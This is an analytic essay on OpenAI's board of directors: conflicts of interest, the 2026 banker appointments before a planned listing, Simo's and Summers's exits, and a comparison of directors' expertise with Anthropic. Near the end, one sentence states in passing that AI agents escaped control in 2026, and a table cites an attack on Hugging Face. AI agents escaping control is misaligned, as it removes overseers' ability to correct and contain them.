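Ogunlesi has a lot of his own money at stake. In March 2026 he held nearly 1.8 million BlackRock shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the December 2025 share price. That was about seven times as many shares as BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, held. Ogunlesi is also entitled to carried interest, a share of the profits, from certain GIP funds, which BlackRock did not name. A single lease to OpenAI would make little difference to BlackRock's share price, but it could matter more to the profits of a fund that owned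 the data centre.

OpenAI has not explained how it handles this overlap or published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Other directors have dealt with their conflicts more openly. The investor Reid Hoffman left the board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with the AI companies he was involved in. Taylor stayed when he launched Sierra, which makes AI chatbots for businesses, but promised to recuse himself whenever the two companies' interests might overlap, as Fortune (2024) reported. Ogunlesi is not known to have made a similar promise.

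If Ogunlesi recused himself whenever the board discussed data centres, OpenAI would lose the expertise it appointed him for. A more sensible rule would let him advise on the overall plan but exclude him from decisions on sites or suppliers that might affect GIP. He would also have to keep OpenAI's plans from his colleagues at BlackRock, though outsiders could hardly check whether he did.

BlackRock must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which one of its directors has a material interest. For 2025 it reported paying $6 million for Ogunlesi's business travel on an aircraft that a company of his leases to GIP, but it listed no dealings with OpenAI. The omission is only weak evidence that there were none, because a seat on OpenAI's board may not count as a material interest in a contract between OpenAI and one of GIP's companies.

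### His part in OpenAI's deals

The recapitalization is the only major transaction in which Ogunlesi has a documented role. OpenAI said the board approved its terms unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. He was a director at the time, so unless he abstained, he voted for it.

His experience should have been useful there. The directors had to decide what the nonprofit should receive in exchange for its existing rights, while Microsoft and other investors were negotiating for their own shares. Besides its shares, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Such a distant and uncertain right is hard to value, but Ogunlesi had spent decades valuing long-term investments.

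No public account describes Ogunlesi negotiating a data centre contract, introducing an investor or opposing a deal. OpenAI announced Stargate within a week of his appointment, so he can't have had much influence over the original plan as a director. He could have had more over the very large contracts for computing power that OpenAI signed after he joined.

### Two bankers join as OpenAI prepares to sell shares

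OpenAI added more financial experience on 21 July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Vélez, a Colombian engineer, founded Nubank in Brazil in 2013 and built it into a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. He was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, an American bank that holds and administers securities for investors. He previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included treasurer and chief risk officer.

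Taylor said the two men's experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people, and the OpenAI Foundation also pointed to their work in philanthropy. The Foundation didn't mention a share listing when it announced the appointments.

The press focused instead on the timing. Quartz reported that OpenAI had sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, when investors valued the company at $852 billion. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential shareholders. Dina called the two appointments the clearest sign so far in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to go public.

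That seems right, although it doesn't rule out the reasons OpenAI gave. Both men already ran listed companies, and Vélez had taken Nubank's parent company public in New York in 2021, so they knew what investors and regulators would demand. If OpenAI had mainly wanted help with philanthropy, it could have put them only on the Foundation's board, as it did with Paul Christiano seven weeks later.

The new directors also strengthened the board's links with Goldman Sachs, which is leading the listing with Morgan Stanley. Vince and Vélez had both worked at Goldman, and Ogunlesi had been on its board until 2024. Many senior financiers have some connection with Goldman, so these links aren't evidence of favouritism. But the directors should be especially careful when they judge the bank's fees and its advice on price and timing.

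OpenAI has since delayed the listing. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported at the end of June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

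By 1 December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately in the meantime, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### What a listing would require of the board

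American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. They also require an audit committee, normally with at least three members, all independent and able to understand financial statements. The committee hires the outside auditor, reviews the accounts and sets up a way for employees to report accounting problems anonymously. A newly listed company has up to a year to fill the committee.

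At OpenAI, one of the committee's hardest jobs would be to check that the accounts gave investors a fair picture of the company's long-term commitments to buy computing power. No first-hand source confirms that Vince chairs an audit committee, and the Foundation didn't mention one when it announced his appointment. He looks like an obvious choice to chair one, though, because he has managed a large bank's risks and finances.

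OpenAI might be exempt from some of the other rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. The exchanges waive that requirement if one shareholder controls more than half of the votes for directors, and the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The exemption would make little difference, however, because the attorneys general already require an independent majority and the exchanges would still require an independent audit committee.

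The exchanges' definition of independence could matter more for Ogunlesi. OpenAI counts him as independent under its own rules. Under the New York Stock Exchange's test, a director isn't independent if payments between the listed company and the director's employer in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. BlackRock, Ogunlesi's employer, had revenue of $24.2 billion in 2025, so he would fail this test only if payments between it and OpenAI exceeded about $480 million in a year.

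Rent that OpenAI paid to a data centre company owned by a GIP fund might not count towards that limit, because the money would go to that company and not directly to BlackRock. The exchange also expects a board to consider whether a director has any other material relationship with the company, which gives OpenAI's directors more discretion.

A stock market listing could at least make the overlap easier to see. Before selling shares, OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus disclosing recent transactions above $120,000 in which a director had a material interest. If Ogunlesi stood to profit significantly from a contract between OpenAI and a company that GIP owns, the contract should appear there.

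## Why did Simo and Summers leave the board in 2025?

Fidji Simo left OpenAI's board to take a senior job under Sam Altman. Larry Summers resigned after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither is known to have fallen out with the other directors over policy. Their exits cut the board from ten members to eight, and OpenAI appointed no new directors for eight months after Summers left.

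### Simo's new job

On 7 May 2025 Altman told OpenAI's staff that Simo would become CEO of Applications and report directly to him. He had planned to wait a few weeks, but a leak forced him to announce it early. In his message, which OpenAI (2025) published the same day, he wrote that OpenAI had become a product company and an infrastructure company as well as a research laboratory, and that each could be a large company of its own.

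Simo was to run a division combining the teams that built and sold OpenAI's products with those that handled its business operations. Altman remained chief executive of the whole company and continued to oversee research, computing power and the safety teams directly.

The post was new, and Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had "carved out" the role for Simo. She stepped down as Instacart's chief executive in mid-August but stayed on as chair of its board, according to Boardroom Alpha, which summarises company filings. She was to start at OpenAI on 18 August and take over at least a third of the company, as Field reported in *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins* (2025).

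OpenAI now had two people with "CEO" in their titles, which led to speculation about Altman's future. *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) cited a report in The Information that Altman had told people he did not want to run all of OpenAI for much longer. Choosing his successor would be one of the board's most important jobs, and Simo, a director, was now an obvious candidate because Altman had given her such a large role.

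### When did Simo give up her seat?

OpenAI is not known to have announced when Simo left the board. Altman's message and Kahn's report both described her as having served on the board for the past year, which suggests that she was still a director in early May, but neither mentioned when she would leave. She was no longer among the nine directors when OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October, so she left between those dates. OpenAI has since omitted her from its published list of directors. The day she became an employee, 18 August, would have been a natural time to leave, but no public record confirms that she did so then.

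The exact date Simo left matters because the board was making its biggest decision of the year, how to restructure OpenAI. Two days before Altman's message, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The terms of the new structure, including how much of the company the nonprofit would own, were not settled until October. If Simo stayed on the board until August, she served as a director for about three months after accepting a job from the chief executive.

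Simo might also have had money at stake. Technology companies usually pay senior executives partly in shares. If OpenAI had promised her some, she would have had a personal interest in how the board divided the company between the nonprofit and everyone else. She could have stayed out of those discussions, but it isn't known whether she did. OpenAI said the board approved the final terms unanimously, but she may have left before the vote.

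The independence rules probably didn't require Simo to leave. The attorneys general required most of the company's directors to be independent, and most still would have been with one more employee on the board. Employees other than Altman had also served on OpenAI's board before, including Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

It was still better that she left, because otherwise Altman could have dismissed one of the people who had the power to dismiss him. An employee on the board can vote against the chief executive. Sutskever did so in November 2023, but he soon publicly regretted it and had left OpenAI within six months.

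### From overseeing Altman to working for him

As a director, Simo could question Altman's plans and vote to remove him. Once she became an executive, she had no vote and depended on him for her job. She would have learned far more about the business, but she could no longer raise concerns with the board as an equal. She would normally have had to raise them through Altman or risk bypassing him.

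Simo's departure made little difference to the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman. If a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him and every director voted, dismissal needed six votes with ten directors and five with nine. If Simo would have voted to dismiss him, five other directors had to agree both before and after she left. If she would have supported him, six others had to agree before she left and five afterwards. But the board lost a director who understood consumer products well enough to question how Altman was running that side of the company.

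The prospect of a job can also weaken a director's oversight while she is still on the board. Someone who hopes to work for the chief executive has a reason not to annoy him by rejecting his plan or asking for an investigation. This can happen without any deal, and she may not notice that she has become less critical.

The date when Altman and Simo began discussing the job is not public. If they began in April 2025, the discussions could have affected only a few weeks of her service on the board. If they began by autumn 2024, the discussions could also have affected her service while the board had to judge OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to restructure the company, which Altman supported.

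Ordinary tests of independence don't detect this problem because they cover a director's past and present ties, not the jobs she may hope to get. OpenAI's nonprofit reported in its 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, that eight of its nine directors were independent at the end of the year. Altman was presumably the exception, so Simo would have counted as independent just over four months before he announced that she would work for him.

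The return also gives some idea of the financial incentive. Simo received $127,500 as a director in 2024. That is generous for part-time work but small compared with what a senior executive can earn at a company that investors valued at about $500 billion the following year. The directors' pay came from related organisations, presumably the businesses the nonprofit controls, and not from the nonprofit itself.

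American law is stricter about auditors who move to a client. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. OpenAI could similarly make directors wait a year before joining management. That would have delayed Simo's start until well into 2026, a long delay for a company growing as fast as OpenAI. A less disruptive rule would require directors to tell the chair as soon as they begin to discuss a job, and keep them out of decisions about the chief executive from then on. OpenAI is not known to have either rule.

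None of this shows that Simo was a weak director, and no former colleague has publicly accused her of going easy on Altman.

There was also a good case for hiring Simo. Companies take a large risk when they recruit a senior executive from outside, because they learn little from interviews about how someone will behave under pressure. Altman had already worked with Simo for more than a year. She had seen OpenAI's finances and plans, and she knew about the conflicts that had nearly destroyed it. Altman called her "uniquely qualified" and cited her work on the board.

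She also had experience that OpenAI needed. She had taken Instacart public in 2023 and built up its advertising business. Kahn reported that by May 2025, Instacart's shares had risen 52% since the listing, compared with 30% for the Nasdaq index.

Simo had made a similar move at Instacart, where she joined the board in January 2021 and became chief executive that August. There she replaced the founder and answered to the board, but at OpenAI she went to work for Sam Altman, whom she had been supervising as a director. Her knowledge of OpenAI may have made her the best person for the job, but the board still lost an independent member.

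### Simo's time in management

*OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, Schiffer's November 2025 interview, described Simo as the person who would eventually decide how to put advertisements into the free version of ChatGPT. She had moved from a board seat, where she could have asked whether advertising was compatible with the nonprofit's mission, to an executive job in which she was responsible for making it work.

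In the same interview, she criticised her former employer Meta, which owns Facebook, for failing to anticipate the risks its products would create in society, and presented OpenAI as a contrast (Fortune, 2025).

Her job soon grew. Besides introducing advertising, she oversaw the launch of ChatGPT Health, the purchase of the technology news show TBPN and work on a "superapp" that would combine several of OpenAI's products. Her title became CEO of AGI deployment. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*, wrote that OpenAI had essentially split in two, with Simo running much of the core business while Altman focused on research and computing.

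On 3 April 2026, OpenAI announced that Simo was taking several weeks of medical leave. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a nervous system disorder that affects heart rate and blood pressure, and had relapsed shortly before she started the job. She told staff that she had put off tests and treatment to keep working.

Simo's medical leave lasted longer than she expected. On 9 July she said she would give up her full-time role and become a part-time adviser to focus fully on her recovery. Brockman, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon were to divide her product and business duties, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).

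Simo had worked full-time in management for less than eight months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Applications Chief Fidji Simo Steps Down Due to Illness* cites a Wall Street Journal report that she had been expected to take on a larger role after OpenAI's stock market listing. Because of her illness, OpenAI lost a possible successor to Altman as well as the head of its main business.

In November 2026 Shopify's *Board of Directors* still described Simo as an adviser to OpenAI. She also sat on the boards of Shopify, the AI infrastructure company Nscale and Chronicle Bio, a biotechnology company she had co-founded. If she returned to OpenAI's board, she would not soon count as independent under stock exchange rules, which generally require a three-year gap after employment at the company.

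### What Summers did on the board

Summers had been US Treasury secretary from 1999 to 2001 and president of Harvard from 2001 to 2006, and he still taught economics there. In *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, Metz (2025) called him a "marquee appointment" whom OpenAI had chosen for his connections to Wall Street and Washington. Those connections were useful because OpenAI needed enormous investment and faced growing attention from governments.

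Summers had more influence on the board than most later directors because he joined so early. As one of the interim board's three members, he helped choose Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo and rewrite the board's rules. He and Bret Taylor oversaw the WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal, and he took part in the decision to keep Altman as chief executive. He was still a director when OpenAI completed its recapitalization.

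OpenAI reported paying him $143,702 for 2024, more than any other outside director. Its tax return lists his average working time as five hours a week, which is probably a standard estimate because OpenAI gave the same figure for every outside director. The figure seems low for someone who helped run a major inquiry early that year.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had opposed Summers in 2023 because he thought him too unpredictable. In public, at least, Summers reliably supported Altman. He endorsed Altman's return, and two months later he and Taylor defended Altman in The Economist against the former directors' criticism. Summers may have been much tougher in private. He is not known to have opposed Altman on any major decision, but directors seldom disclose such disagreements.

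### Summers's resignation

In the week of 10 November 2025, the US House Oversight Committee released a large collection of documents from Epstein's estate, including emails between Epstein and Summers. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. He died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex trafficking charges. The emails showed that Summers had stayed friendly with him long after the guilty plea. In a 2019 exchange, Summers described his dealings with a woman and Epstein commented on how he had handled them, according to Fortune's *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments* (2025).

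No survivor of Epstein's abuse has accused Summers of wrongdoing, and no public evidence suggests he took part in Epstein's crimes, as Hutchinson noted in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (2025).

On Monday 17 November Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and took responsibility for his "misguided decision to continue communicating with Mr. Epstein". He said he would withdraw from public commitments but continue teaching. It was not immediately clear whether the withdrawal included OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI's board*.

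Summers resigned from the board two days later. In his statement, he linked the decision to Monday's announcement and said he was grateful to have served and "excited about the potential of the company". The directors said they respected his decision and thanked him for his "many contributions and the perspective he brought".

Neither statement shows whether the other directors had asked him to resign. Under the early bylaws a majority could have removed him, so he might have resigned to avoid a vote. The two-day delay would fit that explanation, but it could also mean that he was leaving several organisations that week and informing them one at a time.

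The board had good reason to want Summers to leave quickly. Three weeks before he resigned, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed OpenAI to restructure on the understanding that the nonprofit's directors would protect the public. His connection to Epstein would have been a distraction whenever the board had to defend its judgement.

### Did the board know about Epstein?

Much of Summers's relationship with Epstein was already public when Summers joined the board in November 2023, so the other directors could have known about that part. Hutchinson wrote that earlier reports had described a relationship lasting many years, particularly while Summers was president of Harvard. Flight records from lawsuits against Epstein showed that Summers had flown on Epstein's aircraft at least four times. Harvard had received millions of dollars from Epstein before his guilty plea and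 had reviewed those gifts about five years before Summers left OpenAI.

An ordinary background check on Summers should have found his ties to Epstein. There may have been little time for one, since Altman and the old directors agreed on the interim board in the five days after his dismissal. Microsoft's executives discussed Summers's temperament in text messages that have become public, but press accounts of those messages don't mention Epstein.

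The directors then had almost two years to ask him about it. It isn't public whether they did, or whether Summers told them he had stayed in contact with Epstein until 2019. If he told them everything, they may have thought the relationship acceptable until the emails became public. If he disclosed only what was already known, the emails may have surprised them too. OpenAI's statement about his resignation doesn't mention Epstein.

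This criticism applies more to how OpenAI chose the interim board than to how it chose later directors, whose appointments took months. During the crisis, OpenAI had only days to find someone acceptable to both sides, and few people would have thought someone as famous as Summers needed vetting.

Summers lost several other positions in the same week. Bloomberg confirmed that he would no longer be a paid contributor to its television channel, and The New York Times told the Harvard Crimson that it would not renew his contract as an opinion writer. He would also step down as chair of the Center for Global Development and from roles at the Center for American Progress and the Budget Lab at Yale. Harvard announced a new investigation of his association with Epstein. Because OpenAI was one of many organisations he left, a hidden dispute about the company's direction is an unlikely explanation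 for his resignation.

### What did the board lose?

The board also lost some knowledge of its own history when Summers left. Taylor is now the only member of the special committee still on the board. If the WilmerHale review really produced no written report, later directors depend heavily on him to learn what the lawyers found. D'Angelo, who also remains, knows the events as one of the directors who dismissed Altman.

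Three directors could block Altman's dismissal both before and after Summers left. Under the company's two-thirds rule, dismissing him required five of seven eligible votes in October 2025, assuming that nobody from outside the Foundation's board sat on the company's board. After Summers left, it required four of six.

Simo's exit left Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman as the only women on the board. All three directors who joined in 2026 are men, so if nobody else has left, women now hold two of eleven seats, down from three of seven in March 2024.

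When Simo left, the board lost a director who knew how to run a very large consumer product, make money from advertising and prepare a company for the stock market. The Information had pointed to her handling of Instacart's listing when she joined the board. OpenAI kept these skills by hiring her into management, but the board had to judge ChatGPT's first advertisements without her. D'Angelo, who runs Quora, remained on the board and could question management about consumer internet products.

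David Vélez, the founder of Nubank, joined the board in July 2026, at least eight months after Simo left. He replaced part of her experience, because he too had run a large consumer business and taken it public. But he made his career in banking, so he doesn't replace her experience of running a social network that depends on advertising.

Summers brought connections on Wall Street and in Washington and a lifetime's work in economics. Other directors cover the financial side of his expertise well. Adebayo Ogunlesi already gave the board strong links to investors, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of BNY, added more when he joined with Vélez. Vince has also spent years dealing with financial regulators and sits on an international advisory board for Singapore's central bank, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards*.

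Summers's departure left the board without his knowledge of economic policy. None of the current directors is known as an economist or has run a country's economic policy. Paul Nakasone and Paul Christiano have both worked for the US government, but on national security and the evaluation of AI models. The gap matters because OpenAI's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, and the company defines AGI partly by its ability to do economically valuable work. If OpenAI succeeds, the directors will have to consider what happens to people whose jobs AGI can do and how to share the gains.

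## What does the mix of expertise reveal about OpenAI's priorities?

The six outsiders who joined the board between March 2024 and January 2025 came from six fields. OpenAI presents this variety as a strength, while critics see a group better suited to growing a business than to restraining one. The directors' biographies can help decide between these views, but only if every director is judged by the same rule.

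### Six careers compared

Many companies look for gaps on their boards with a skills matrix, a table showing which directors have each kind of experience the board needs. OpenAI hasn't published one, but the biographies it released with each appointment contain enough information to build a small one.

The table below counts only posts that directors held when they joined or earlier. A director's main field is the field of their most senior jobs. Running a large organisation means leading a company, a government agency, a university, a major charity or a multinational's business in one country, but not a university department. Leading a university does not count as charity leadership. AI research means published work on machine learning. "No" means OpenAI's biography of the director shows no such experience.

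| Director | Main field | Ran a large organisation | Listed company board | Charity leadership | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Health and philanthropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fidji Simo | Consumer technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Cybersecurity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning | No | No | No | Yes |
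| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure finance | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The six appointees' main fields don't overlap, partly because the categories are so narrow. They would overlap under broader categories, since Seligman, Simo and Ogunlesi all spent most of their senior careers in business, and Desmond-Hellmann spent part of hers there.

In the other columns the six look much more alike. Five had run a large organisation and four had sat on the boards of listed companies. According to OpenAI, Ogunlesi was a director of three when he joined: BlackRock, the golf business Topgolf Callaway Brands and the oil producer Kosmos Energy. Only Kolter had done AI research. Some entries are debatable; for example, Kolter's work on attacks against AI models could also count as cybersecurity. But no reasonable change to the rule would classify a second member as an AI researcher.

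OpenAI recruited people from different fields, most of whom had leadership experience. This fits Satya Nadella's comment that the new board needed maturity more than a background in safety.

### What the old board had and lacked

By contrast, all six members of the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 worked in technology or technology policy, and none specialized in law, finance, medicine or cybersecurity.

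The directors before the crisis knew more about AI. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Brockman had helped to build the company, and Toner was an AI policy researcher. The weakness was that the two with the most technical knowledge worked for the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. Kolter does not work for him. When Kolter joined, the board had less technical knowledge of AI than before the crisis, but its expertise was more independent of the chief executive.

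Two governance advisers quoted in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) described gaps on the interim board within days of its appointment. Greg Lau of RSR Partners wanted the board to have more knowledge of AI. Patricia Lenkov, who runs the recruitment firm Agility Executive Search, asked for knowledge of law and cybersecurity, more governance experience, and perspectives from other parts of the world.

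OpenAI filled four of these five gaps in less than nine months, starting with law and governance in March 2024 and ending with AI in August.

OpenAI took much longer to get the views from abroad that it wanted. Simo is French and Ogunlesi was born in Nigeria, but both had built their careers largely in the United States. David Vélez, who joined in July 2026, was the first new director to run a company whose main business is outside the United States.

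The advisers' list shouldn't be treated as a neutral standard, though. Lenkov also told MacLellan that the directors had to communicate their "unequivocal support for Sam Altman", because instability at the top would distract the staff. She said this more than a week before OpenAI's special committee hired lawyers to investigate him. Her advice would suit a company whose main problem was turmoil, but a nonprofit board also has to be able to conclude that its chief executive is at fault.

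Tom Chavez, a technology entrepreneur, proposed in The Information a board with a data ethicist, a philosopher of mind, a neuroscientist, a computer scientist with expertise across disciplines, and a political strategist. OpenAI appointed at most one of the five, the computer scientist, if Kolter's work on both engineering and machine learning counts as expertise across disciplines.

Chavez blamed the crisis on a board that was out of step with management and investors, and he wanted OpenAI to balance safety against its commercial interests. Even so, three of his five specialists study minds or ethics. OpenAI evidently had a narrower idea of what the board needed to know. It may have thought that a philosopher could advise the company without a vote, but so could a general or a banker.

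### Three explanations for the mix

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was maturing and filled the gaps that any large company would fill. OpenAI describes its choices this way. When Ogunlesi joined, OpenAI said he complemented the board's existing depth in technology, AI safety, cybersecurity, regulation, economics, nonprofits and governance. That list did not include infrastructure or corporate finance, which he brought to the board. This explanation has some support because Lau and Lenkov named most of the gaps before OpenAI filled them, so OpenAI couldn't have invented them afterwards to justify appointing people it wanted for other reasons.

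Critics think OpenAI put commercial growth and political standing ahead of safety and the nonprofit's mission. Zvi Mowshowitz and former employee Rosie Campbell criticised the new directors' lack of background in AI safety. The order of the appointments supports this criticism. Bret Taylor had promised in November 2023 that the board would cover safety, yet the first safety researcher was the fifth of the six new directors to join. By then OpenAI had appointed a former head of the NSA, who could help its reputation in Washington as well as its security.

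In a September 2026 review for the campaign group Not For Private Gain, Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and four colleagues made a related argument about the directors' other interests. They found that most of the directors were entangled enough with OpenAI's business that it could affect their judgement when profit and the mission conflict. They didn't claim to know why OpenAI chose anyone, and their concern applies whatever the reasons were.

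Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, is less critical of the restructuring. She thinks the final settlement protects the nonprofit better than the earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker, in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI had no overall design and appointed whoever could help with its latest problem. Dina took this view of Vélez and Robin Vince, the two bankers who joined in July 2026, writing that "the timing is the story". NeoFeed also linked their appointments to OpenAI's work on its governance before a stock market listing. This explanation fits the order of appointments better than the others. OpenAI recruited experienced directors after a governance crisis, a safety researcher after its best-known safety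 researchers resigned, and an infrastructure investor as it prepared to build data centres.

The three explanations can overlap. A company may fill an ordinary gap because a crisis exposed it, and a board that cares most about growth will tend to notice threats to growth.

### Do the dates prove anything?

Each appointment came close to an event that seems to explain it.

| Appointment | Event nearby | Time between them |
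|---|---|---|
| Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo, March 2024 | OpenAI announces the end of the WilmerHale review | Same day |
| Nakasone, June 2024 | OpenAI forms the Safety and Security Committee | 16 days after the event |
| Kolter, August 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | About 12 weeks after the event |
| Ogunlesi, January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners launch Stargate | One week before the event |
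| Vélez and Vince, July 2026 | OpenAI files a confidential draft prospectus | The month after the event |
| Christiano, September 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | 7 weeks after the event |

The matches could be coincidence, because OpenAI is always in the news for something. Elon Musk's lawsuits fit the dates of the first three almost as well, though they presumably didn't prompt the appointments. He first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the March appointments. He dropped that case on 11 June, two days before Nakasone joined, and filed a new one on 5 August, three days before Kolter joined.

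Recruiting directors also takes too long for many of these events to have prompted the appointments. OpenAI took more than three months to find its first new directors after Taylor set out the criteria. Anthropic seems no faster. Jay Kreps resigned from its board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

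If a search for a director usually takes several months, OpenAI can't have first considered Nakasone because of the committee it formed in May 2024. More likely, the company was already talking to him, and it formed the committee and appointed him out of the same concern about security. Kolter joined long enough after the May resignations that they could have prompted the search, though the timing doesn't prove it. Ogunlesi joined before Stargate was public, but the board could have known about the plan for months.

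The timing of an appointment can mislead readers about the reason for it. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned to draw attention to irresponsible AI development the day before Paul Christiano's appointment, and added that "it seems to have worked". But OpenAI could hardly have recruited Christiano overnight, since the Foundation's announcement already explained how he would recuse himself in his government job.

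Serious problems that did not lead to an appointment are a better test of OpenAI's priorities. Not For Private Gain cites lawsuits, including one by Florida's attorney general, alleging that OpenAI does too little to protect minors. None of the nine outsiders who joined the board between March 2024 and September 2026 is known mainly for work on child safety or mental health. The board also went without an economist after Larry Summers left.

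OpenAI therefore seems to appoint directors in response to some of its latest problems but not others. The problems that led to appointments mostly concerned whether OpenAI could govern itself, protect its models, raise money or control its most powerful systems. Companies normally leave harm to particular groups of users to their staff and outside advisers, so the lack of appointments to address it isn't damning. But it suggests that the board doesn't try to represent everyone AI might affect.

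### What the 2026 appointments add

The appointments of 2026 help test the three explanations, all of which fit the earlier appointments reasonably well. If OpenAI was simply filling gaps, it should have replaced the expertise it lost when Simo and Summers left, and it partly did. Vélez had run a large consumer business and knew markets outside the United States. But OpenAI appointed no economist, and Vince brought financial knowledge that the board already had in Ogunlesi. Vince fills a gap only if we define the gap as experience of running a listed company or checking its accounts. That definition is reasonable, but it is easier to choose once we know whom OpenAI picked.

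The two bankers are the best evidence that commercial growth came first. Not For Private Gain found that both men run companies that are significant enough as OpenAI customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Nubank and BNY want good service at a low price, which may make their chief executives demanding critics of OpenAI's products. But the companies also have reason to want new models quickly, and a director who has built part of his company on OpenAI's technology may find it harder to support a long delay.

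The OpenAI Foundation also cited the two men's charitable work, and their interest in it seems genuine. Vélez and his wife run a philanthropic organisation that supports democratic governance and education in Latin America, and Vince sits on the boards of a New York hospital and an arts centre. But their charitable work doesn't explain why both also joined the company's board.

Christiano's appointment is the strongest evidence that the board cares about more than growth and its reputation with investors. He publicly doubts that OpenAI is on track to make AI safe enough, so a board with only those concerns would have had little reason to choose him months before a possible share sale.

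The attorneys general required a second director who served only the Foundation, which explains why OpenAI needed to act before late October but not why it picked Christiano. Moving a sitting director would have met the requirement. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board, which suggests that it expected to do this. Instead it chose a prominent outsider with the expertise in safety oversight that Not For Private Gain had just asked for. The OpenAI Foundation also said it wanted "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

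A more careful version of the critics' argument, based on voting rights, still holds. The board's two AI safety researchers, Kolter and Christiano, can vote at the Foundation but not at the company, while both bankers can vote at both. This separation helps to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure, but it also means that the two people who best understand the technology's dangers can't vote when OpenAI Group's board sets a budget, approves a contract or decides whether to keep the chief executive.

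The idea that OpenAI appoints directors to deal with its latest problem would have best predicted its 2026 appointments, since bankers joined ahead of a listing and an alignment researcher joined after AI agents escaped control. But this is weaker evidence for the idea than it seems, because OpenAI faced so many problems that year that the appointment of a diplomat, an energy executive or a child psychologist would have fit just as easily.

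### A comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it is also a public benefit corporation, competes directly with OpenAI and has tried to protect its mission from investors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

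The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board in 2025. Anthropic cited his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Chris Liddell followed in February 2026. According to Anthropic, he had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported that he had also played a key role in taking General Motors public. Later that year the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drugmaker Novartis. Anthropic stressed that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

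Anthropic's trust also recruited specialists. Anthropic said one of them, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, would help with AI's effect on global security. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Nobel laureate in economics, joined in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs that October (Kahn, 2026).

| Background | OpenAI's board | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's trust |
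|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | Desmond-Hellmann | Narasimhan | – |
| Consumer technology | Simo | Hastings | – |
| Finance | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Liddell | – |
| Law | Seligman | – | – |
| National security | Nakasone | – | Fontaine |
| Economic policy | Summers | – | Bernanke |
| Science | Kolter, Christiano | – | Stubbs |

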